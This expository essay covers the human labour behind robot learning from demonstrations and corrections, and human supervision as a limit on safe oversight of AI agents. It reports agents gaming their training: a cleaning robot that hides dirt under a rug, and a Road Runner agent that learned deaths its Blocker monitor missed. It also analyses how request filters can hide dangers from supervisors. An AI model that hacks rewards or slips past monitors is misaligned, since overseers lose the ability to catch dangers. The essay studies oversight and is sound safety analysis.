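π0.5's success depended more on the training method than on the number of demonstrations. Cowling first used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original network fixed and trains a small number of added weights, here 0.07% of the total. The resulting policies succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, and more demonstrations didn't help. Cowling then used the same demonstrations to train the whole part of the network that produces actions, about 17% of the weights, and these policies succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts. LoRA may not have caused the earlier failures, because one LoRA policy went from 0 to 5 successes in 10 attempts when Cowling made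 each training step ten times larger. But someone who had tried only the first method could have spent days recording more demonstrations without fixing the problem.

Small tests can also lead people to record more demonstrations unnecessarily. Cowling tested some trained policies twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The two scores differed by 2 successes on average, and a third of the arrangements had a different outcome the second time. If two policies are tested ten times each, their scores have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even with 40 attempts, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so ACT's 37 successes against π0.5's 30 don't establish that ACT was better with 100 demonstrations.

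More reliable tests take more of someone's time. Putting the balls back took 20 seconds per attempt, or about seven hours over the whole study, while the 200 demonstrations lasted less than an hour in total. A count of demonstrations leaves out this testing time, even though the person needs the test results to decide whether to record more.

### Hours of clothes folding

For longer tasks, hours of recording are a more natural unit. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had operators steer a two-armed robot on wheels through household jobs, then trained a policy on increasing amounts of clothes-folding data. The policy succeeded 34% of the time with 30 hours of data, 84% with 120 hours and 82% with 160.

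The 160 hours contained 8,000 runs, or about 72 seconds per run. Between 30 and 120 hours, each additional percentage point of success took about 1.8 hours of recording. The next 40 hours, roughly 2,000 runs, brought no improvement. Success fell by two points, a drop small enough to be noise. These hours cover only finished recordings and exclude the time operators spent arranging the clothes and a reviewer spent on the final manual check.

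Xu and colleagues also tested corrections. Several robots carried out whole tasks, and an operator took over when one failed. Three rounds of corrections raised the success rate for folding from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. They conclude that corrections keep helping after more demonstrations stop helping, because the remaining failures happen in states that only the robot reaches. This is plausible and agrees with the smaller intervention studies described earlier.

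However, the two experiments used different policies. The correction experiment started from a policy trained on 18,695 runs of ten sub-tasks, which was much worse at folding than the policy trained on 120 hours of folding data. The first two rounds of corrections brought it to about the level the other policy had reached with demonstrations alone, and the third raised it further. To show that corrections still improve a policy after demonstrations stop helping, the researchers would have had to start from the policy that had levelled off.

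The paper also gives no hours for the corrections, so we can't compare the cost of a percentage point gained each way. It does give the rule for dividing the correction runs among N sub-tasks. Sub-task i gets the share

wᵢ = 0.05 + (1 − 0.05N) · (1.05 − sᵢ) / Σⱼ (1.05 − sⱼ),

where s is the current success rate. Every sub-task gets at least 5%, so that the robot doesn't forget what it can already do, and the rest goes mainly to those with the most failures. Suppose there are ten sub-tasks, with folding at 58% and the other nine at 90%. Folding then gets about 18% of the correction runs and each of the others about 9%. A fair price for the improvement in folding would therefore need the hours for folding alone, including the time operators spent watching.

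### New places and objects

Demonstrations may also stop helping because the later ones resemble the earlier ones. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot that could do a task in a new environment with a new object. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with many objects in many environments, and tested the resulting policies on real robots more than 15,000 times.

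Performance in new places roughly followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects, so adding more kept helping, but by smaller amounts. Recording more demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon had little effect. Extra demonstrations stopped helping soonest when each environment had its own object. In that case, Lin and colleagues found that policies trained on a quarter of the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them.

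"Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation" recommends visiting as many environments as possible, for example 32, and recording 50 demonstrations in each, using a different object in each environment. Robots trained this way on two tasks succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. Four people collected enough data for both tasks in one afternoon.

The plan requires 1,600 demonstrations. Recording the same number in one kitchen would save the labour of moving 31 times, but the robot would probably be less reliable elsewhere.

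This is consistent with Cowling's results, in which ACT improved a lot between 12 and 100 demonstrations on the same table. Lin and colleagues also found that adding demonstrations in an environment helps only up to a certain number. Cowling tested the arm only with balls in the area the recordings covered, so the results don't show how well it would do on another table.

### The time behind one demonstration

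How long a demonstration takes depends heavily on the equipment. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scissor-shaped gripper that lets people feel how hard they are squeezing an object. A person can hold one in each hand and do the task without a robot, or use the same pair to control a two-armed robot from a distance (teleoperation).

Three people who had never operated a robot tried FOMI both as handheld grippers and for teleoperation, along with four other devices. They did the same four tasks with each setup: moving fragile chips without breaking them, inserting a tube, washing a dish and opening a zipped pouch. Together they spent 90 minutes on each task with each setup. In that time they recorded 198 successful chip demonstrations with the handheld FOMI grippers, 65 by teleoperation with FOMI and 2 by teleoperation with virtual-reality controllers. On average, that is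 one every 27 seconds, 83 seconds and 45 minutes, respectively.

Across all four tasks, people using FOMI recorded an average of 17.8 handheld demonstrations or 8.4 teleoperated ones in ten minutes. Shen and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on both kinds, and each version attempted each task 22 times. The times below are estimates based on the average recording speeds.

| Demonstrations per task | Estimated recording time | Average success |
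|---|---|---|
| 25 handheld | 14 minutes | 42.0% |
| 50 handheld | 28 minutes | 59.1% |
| 100 handheld | 56 minutes | 78.4% |
| 25 teleoperated | 30 minutes | 70.5% |

With 25 demonstrations of each kind, the teleoperated ones gave much better results. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because those demonstrations were recorded on the robot that would do the task, so the cameras and movements matched exactly.

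Teleoperation still did better for the same recording time. Half an hour was enough to record 25 teleoperated demonstrations or about 53 handheld ones. With 50 handheld demonstrations, the success rate was 59.1%, ten fewer successes in 88 attempts than with the 25 teleoperated ones. That difference could be chance, but recording twice as many demonstrations in the same time clearly didn't make the handheld method twice as good. If the handheld success rate rises steadily between 50 and 100 demonstrations, matching half an hour of teleoperation would take about 45 minutes of handheld recording.

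Handheld recording was on average 2.1 times as fast as teleoperation, but it was about three times as fast for the chips and only 1.4 times as fast for washing the dish. These figures exclude the time spent putting objects back and recovering from failures. If every attempt needed a 20-second reset, as in Cowling's tests, the average advantage would fall to about 1.7 times.

Handheld recording has other advantages besides speed. It doesn't occupy a robot, so several people can record at once without buying several robots. The data can also be used for more than one make of robot. A policy trained on 25 handheld demonstrations of the pouch task succeeded 68.2% of the time on a different make of robot with the same gripper and wrist camera.

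### Attempts that nobody counts

A dataset's demonstration count usually includes only successful demonstrations. In *FOMI*, people failed in 13% of handheld attempts and 24% of teleoperated ones. The failure rate was far higher in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026).

A robot arm has to reach a cube without hitting an obstacle. A camera keeps a simulated copy of the workspace up to date, and the arm tries each movement in simulation before making it for real. If a larger obstacle appears and the policy fails, it trains again in the simulation. An operator can help by steering the virtual arm with a hand controller.

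One operator needed 230 attempts to produce ten acceptable demonstrations, because each demonstration had to reach the goal within five seconds without touching anything. The attempts took 35 minutes and yielded about 43 seconds of usable movement. At that rate, recording an hour of usable movement would take about two days of nonstop work. The operator rated the effort at 90 out of 100.

Sun and colleagues then tried an easier requirement, in which the operator had to guide the arm past the obstacle but could stop short of the goal. Ten acceptable demonstrations now took 77 attempts and 10 minutes, and the overall workload score fell from 60.8 to 46.7. With the researchers' own learning method, which combines demonstrations with trial and error, policies trained on the complete demonstrations succeeded in all test attempts. Those trained on the partial ones averaged 83% or 100%, depending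 on the version of the method. The extra 25 minutes of human work therefore raised average final success by at most 17 percentage points. It also made training more reliable, since all 12 training runs with the complete demonstrations met the researchers' standard for stable success, compared with 8 of 12 with the partial ones.

Trial and error without demonstrations also succeeded every time in this scene. The complete demonstrations helped mainly during training, when the virtual arm touched something in about 130 of 3,000 attempts instead of 422. In a harder scene with an added pillar, policies trained without demonstrations always failed, while those trained with ten demonstrations from a program succeeded 83% of the time on average. With a tall box instead of the pillar, the researchers' method did no better with demonstrations than trial and error did without them, but an older method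 succeeded every time. The effect of ten demonstrations thus depended on the scene and the learning method.

These results are from the simulated copy, and one person gave all the demonstrations in a single session. Someone with more practice would probably need fewer attempts.

### Demonstrations made by a computer

A computer can also produce the demonstrations, as in *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026), where a person films the workspace for about a minute and writes an instruction such as "put the blue block into the red bowl".

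1. It builds a three-dimensional copy of the scene from the video.
2. A language model turns the instruction into a goal and a test for success, using a fixed list of conditions that a program can check.
3. A planning program finds 50 different ways to do the task in simulation.
4. The system moves the objects around, adapts the planned movements to match, and discards attempts that fail its checks.
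5. It renders what the robot's cameras would have seen, which completes the demonstrations.

About two thirds of the adapted attempts fail the checks in step 4. In the study with the hand controller, failed attempts took up most of the operator's time, but here they take only computer time.

Sato and colleagues trained π0.5 on either 1,000 generated demonstrations or 100 teleoperated ones and tested it on a real arm. On the block task, it succeeded 93.3% of the time with the generated data and 86.7% with the teleoperated data. On a task with two pieces of fruit, it succeeded 86.7% and 80.0% of the time. Each test had only 15 attempts, so each difference is a single success, and the safest conclusion is that the two datasets were about equally good. SmolVLA also did about equally well with either dataset on the block task, but on the fruit task it succeeded once with the generated data and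 four times with the teleoperated data.

Setting up the system took 36 minutes for the block task and 95 for the fruit task, mostly because of planning. Each generated demonstration then took a few seconds. Sato and colleagues calculate that generating demonstrations becomes faster than teleoperation beyond 73 demonstrations for the block task and 168 for the fruit task. Their calculation compares equal numbers of demonstrations, although a generated one is less useful for training. If "a few seconds" means three, the 1,000 generated demonstrations of the block task took about 86 minutes, including setup, and the 100 teleoperated ones took about 54. Teleoperation would then have been the faster way to reach roughly the same success rate.

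However, the computer works by itself for nearly all of those 86 minutes, whereas teleoperation takes a person's full attention. DREAM needs one scan, one camera calibration, one instruction and a few photographs of each object, whether it produces 100 demonstrations or 1,000. (The reported times don't list the calibration separately.) To measure human labour, we would therefore have to count workspaces, objects and tasks, each of which needs some human work, rather than demonstrations.

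### What a demonstration costs in dollars

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DemoFoundry*, put a price on both kinds. In their system, an AI coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, builds a simulated scene from reference images and writes a program that performs the task. A video model then makes the simulation look like a real recording. They estimate that the programming costs about $9 per task and that each 30-second demonstration adds $0.765 of computing. The average price for N demonstrations is therefore

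9/N + 0.765 dollars,

or about $0.86 each for 100. For a human demonstration of the same length they use $2.42, from a published estimate of $290 per usable hour of data. By these figures, generating demonstrations becomes cheaper from the sixth one onwards.

The researchers tested policies on a two-armed robot in three tasks: putting a can in a tray, stacking blocks and putting a pen in a holder. The results below are for π0.5, with 30 attempts at each task, and the costs are calculated from the prices above.

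| Demonstrations per task | Estimated cost per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 human | $121 | 62.2% |
| 50 generated | $47 | 60.0% |
| 100 generated | $86 | 77.8% |
| 200 generated | $162 | 85.6% |
| 50 human and 100 generated | $207 | 82.2% |

Here, unlike in DREAM, a generated demonstration helped about as much as a human one. Adding 100 generated demonstrations to 50 human ones raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but 200 generated ones alone did about as well as the combination and cost less. Human demonstrations that have already been recorded are still worth using, since they add no further cost.

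The prices are rough because Wang and colleagues assumed the computing time per demonstration instead of measuring it over a full production run. The prices also leave out the cost of training the video model the researchers started from. That training used 1,884 pairs of real and simulated videos, and the real ones came from four public collections of robot recordings. As with pretraining, the count leaves out earlier human work that contributed to the result.

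The human price comes from a company's blog post and includes processing as well as recording. At that price, the first 120 hours of Xu and colleagues' folding data would have cost about $35,000, and the further 40 hours, which brought no improvement, nearly $12,000. But the cost of a usable hour depends on wages, equipment and above all how many attempts fail. At $290 per usable hour, the ten demonstrations that took 35 minutes with the hand controller would cost about $3.50 in total, which is too little for more than half an hour of skilled work.

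### One demonstration and a lot of practice

Another way to reduce the number of demonstrations is to let the robot practise. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present AutoSERL, a method that uses a single demonstration to guide trial and error on the real robot. They tested it on six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, hanging up a spoon and pulling open a drawer.

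As the robot practises, the program compares the robot's position with a moving section of the demonstrated path. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from that section, the program steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards along the path. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point on the path and replays the next part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten of these interventions, the program stops intervening.

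After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts at every task. Behaviour cloning with 20 demonstrations succeeded in only 5 attempts with the USB connector and 2 with a plug. In the plug task, the robot also became faster than the demonstration it learned from, taking 54 steps instead of 99.

The tasks suited a single demonstration because, in the main tests, the robot and the objects always started in the same positions. The robot then learned through practice to move more precisely than it could by copying alone. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres, and AutoSERL still did better than SERL, a similar method without the automatic interventions. They acknowledge that one demonstration may not be enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

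Besides giving the demonstration, someone has to replay it on the robot to choose the two recovery points, and someone has to mark whether the practice attempts succeed. If that person has to stay for the whole of training, their hours measure the labour better than the single demonstration does.

In HIL-SERL, a person corrects the robot during practice. It started with 20 demonstrations per task and took 237 minutes of training in total to succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts at all six tasks. AutoSERL used 95% fewer demonstrations and took 154 minutes. Not counting the time to record demonstrations, the time for which someone might have to be present fell by only about a third, though their work was lighter because they no longer had to steer the robot.

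## Human labour as a limit on safe supervision

If supervising a machine takes more hours than people can give, they will do it less carefully or stop. The number of demonstrations, answers and corrections a learner needs therefore affects safety as well as cost. Companies deploy AI agents largely to save human work, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of effective oversight can undermine that benefit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that people review an agent's requests less well when the requests come too often or when they are reviewing under time pressure.

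### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues posed *scalable oversight* as a research problem in 2016. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), they meant the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. Someone could judge an office-cleaning robot very well by inspecting every room for an hour, but not after each of the thousands of runs that training may take. Training then has to rely on a signal that needs less human time, such as a camera that detects visible dirt, and a robot can score well on that by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

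*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. More hours of supervision might not help, because the supervisor may be unable to tell good work from bad. The results were encouraging. People who could consult an unreliable chatbot did much better on the test tasks than people or the chatbot alone.

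The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the main difficulty is still labour. A person could eventually understand each of an agent's actions, but there may be so many that this would take too much time. Better methods would let people oversee more actions per hour without lowering the quality of oversight. The quantitative and qualitative definitions of the problem coincide only for extremely subtle actions, where checking just one would use up a project's whole budget.

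Counts of demonstrations and corrections are relevant mainly to the labour version of the problem. Little research addresses this version for today's agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of software developers, found that most work on human oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled tests of artificial checking tasks. The most complete calculation of the hours involved is older and comes from work on Atari games.

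### Watching for disasters

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a four-step method meant to let a program learn by trial and error without ever causing a disaster.

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person blocks it if it would be disastrous. A safe action replaces it, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The computer records each observation and whether the person blocked the action.
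3. A neural network, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions.
4. The Blocker takes over from the person and oversees the agent from then on.

The person labels every observation only as "safe" or "disastrous", so they don't need to be good at the game. The researchers had to choose what to count as a disaster. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting the player's own defences in Space Invaders.

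The human time is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the average time per judgement, ρ is the number of observations for each one that involves a disastrous action, and N is the number of disastrous examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per judgement, the agent attempted a disaster once in 166 observations, and the Blocker learned from 120 examples. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

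With this much supervision, the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without any disasters, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, so the 4.4 hours of supervision were needed only once for that game.

### Why safer agents take longer to supervise

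The new Pong agent made mistakes constantly. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that reliably from the start, the person would have needed about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

| Observations per attempted disaster | Watching time per example | Watching time for 120 examples |
|---|---|---|
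| 166 | 2.2 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 13 minutes | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.2 hours | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 22 hours | 111 days |

These figures count 24-hour days of watching, so the last row would take one person working 40 hours a week about 15 months. Someone has to watch a safer agent for longer to see each example of danger. Saunders and colleagues note that a faster learner can increase the human labour, because it soon stops making the mistakes that the Blocker needs to learn from.

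Even an agent this careful still needs a Blocker. After the Pong agent had mastered the game, it kept attempting disasters in about one game out of a hundred. The attempts stopped entirely only when the researchers froze its network and made it always take its highest-rated action. While it was still learning, it seemed to forget how bad the forbidden zone was, because it had no recent experience of it. At one attempt per 100,000 frames, an agent that played for 100 million frames would make about 1,000 attempts.

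Some dangers also take a long time to reach. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to find them all. They estimated that a human would have to watch for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per judgement, as in Pong, judging every frame would take about two and a half years without a break.

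The figures are from 2017, and learning methods have improved a great deal since. But pretrained policies start out more competent, which puts them closer to the bottom of the table than the top. The formula also rests on the optimistic assumption that someone who has seen nothing go wrong for 22 hours is still paying full attention.

### Reducing the hours

The simplest way to shorten supervision is to start the agent near the danger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained simulated robots to reach a target or run forward without hitting an obstacle or crossing a boundary. During the supervised period, they sometimes started the robot close to the obstacle. They also hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the robot wouldn't learn to avoid it too soon. Supervision took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot.

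Each judgement took about 0.1 seconds because the person only had to decide whether the robot was hitting the obstacle. At that speed, a person could judge 108,000 observations in three hours. At the 0.8 seconds per judgement needed for Pong, the same number would have taken 24 hours, so choosing a danger that was easy to recognise accounted for much of the saving. Xu and colleagues don't report how long supervision would have taken without the special starting positions.

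Starting near the hazard assumes that someone already knows where it is. That is reasonable for a wall or a hot stove, but the method can't reveal dangers nobody has thought of. Someone would also have to block a real robot in time. Xu and colleagues suggest using existing accident records instead, which would reduce the time people spend watching but only cover accidents that have already happened.

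The timing of an agent's questions can matter more than their number. In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), an agent on a small grid has to reach a goal without falling into water. In unfamiliar surroundings it stops and offers two moves, and a simulated parent picks one or rejects both. After asking f times in the same surroundings, it asks again with probability pᶠ, so it always asks the first time. After three questions, it asks again 12.5% of the time if p is 0.5, and 97% of the time if p is 0.99. The parent can also compare recorded clips of the agent's behaviour afterwards.

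| Training method | Answers from the parent | Deaths during training |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error alone | 0 | 2,300 |
| Comparing recorded clips only | 51 | 47 |
| Asking before moves, p = 0.5 | 31 | 15 |
| Asking before moves, p = 0.99 | 49 | 0.6 |

The agent died an average of 47 times when the parent only compared clips, but less than once when the agent asked most cautiously, although the parent gave about 50 answers in both cases. Answers about past behaviour came too late to prevent the first fall. With the less cautious setting, the parent gave 18 fewer answers and the agent died about 14 more times. These averages are from 1,000 trials, but the parent was a program that never made mistakes, and a real supervisor would sometimes approve a bad move.

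Replacing the person with a Blocker saves the most time, but the Blocker can fail in situations the person never labelled. In Road Runner, the third game that Saunders and colleagues tested, the agent has to escape from a coyote. Dying at the right moment lets it repeat the first level and score more points, so training rewards deaths that the Blocker doesn't recognise. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to die in such a way by running along the top of the screen and waiting in the corner for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

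The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Those 20 minutes probably helped more than another hour of watching would have. The agent still died about once in 10,000 frames.

### Do fewer requests make supervision safer?

A robot that learns from few demonstrations and rarely asks for help leaves its supervisor more time for the cases that matter. Suppose a group of robots makes 2,000 requests for help a day, ten of which involve a danger, and one person has 400 minutes to answer them. The person has 12 seconds per request and notices half of the dangers. An improved version of the robots filters out requests that look routine and passes on only 200. The person now has two minutes per request and notices 95% of the dangers in those 200.

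If nine of the ten dangers pass the filter, the person catches 8.6 of them on average, up from five without the filter. If only four pass, the person catches 3.8, so the robots are more dangerous even though the supervisor is less busy and more accurate. With these invented figures, the filter has to pass on at least 53% of the dangers to be worth using. *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly proves that an agent can minimise oversight without losing its safety guarantees, but only under certain structural conditions.

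The figure of 95% may also be too generous. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more of the defects on some tasks than on others. More time would help such a supervisor only if they knew what to check. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and extra time may not solve this problem either.

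The stronger reason for doubt is that a good average can hide a rare failure, including when a robot decides it has had enough demonstrations. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up in one run out of a thousand. A set of 100 ordinary demonstrations has a 90% chance of not including it. A robot that fails in that situation but handles everything else perfectly will succeed 99.9% of the time. But a thousand such robots, each doing ten runs a day, would together meet the danger about ten times a day.

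Testing the robot also takes human labour. To be 95% confident that a robot fails in fewer than one run in a thousand, someone has to see it succeed in about 3,000 runs in a row. If a run takes 17 seconds and resetting the objects takes 20, as in Cowling's study of the ball-and-basket task, the test takes 31 hours. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, it takes about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. As with the Pong agent, the human time grows in proportion to how rare the danger is.

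A teacher can shorten this by demonstrating the dangerous situation on purpose. A method that needs 20 ordinary demonstrations instead of 100 leaves time to do that. Efficient learning can therefore make a robot safer if the teacher uses the saved time this way and knows which situations to show. If the teacher finishes sooner instead, the robot has the same average performance as before and may have seen fewer rare situations.

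### How many vehicles one person can support

Driverless cars are the clearest example of deployed machines that share a few human helpers. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (February 2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, although not all of them are on the road at once. The fleet drives four million miles a week, so at an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 vehicles would be moving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent.

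Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took, on average, less than 1.8 minutes of an agent's working time, including time spent waiting for requests. This is far less labour than in the robot experiments where someone watched a single robot throughout.

Waymo's agents can support so many cars because they respond to requests instead of watching the cars. A car sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, an agent usually answers within seconds, and the car can follow or reject the advice. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo said that the car resolves most requests itself before an agent answers, and that the number of requests per mile has fallen over time.

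The ratio therefore depends on how often the cars request help, which the public doesn't know. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all of them refused to answer, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A low rate of requests could mean that the cars rarely need help or that they fail to detect when they do. The ratio can also change. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported that by June the fleet had 3,500 vehicles and provided over 500,000 paid rides a week, but it gave no new figure for agents.

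An hour of remote work can also involve different tasks at different companies. As a last resort, Tesla's remote operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, and an operator who is driving one car can't help another.

Waymo's safety record shows why averages and rare situations need separate attention. According to the company's letter, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. Yet in August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for as Waymo expanded to new cities. Both can be true because a situation too rare to affect the average in one city may come up regularly across fifteen.

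Asking a person doesn't always help. In one incident described in the Markey report, a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The companies had all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Because the car had asked for help and someone had answered, a count of requests or interventions would have recorded the exchange as supervision working normally.

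Companies can also plan for staff shortages. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A shortage then causes delays instead of danger, provided the truck detects that it needs help and has somewhere safe to stop. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available to passengers.
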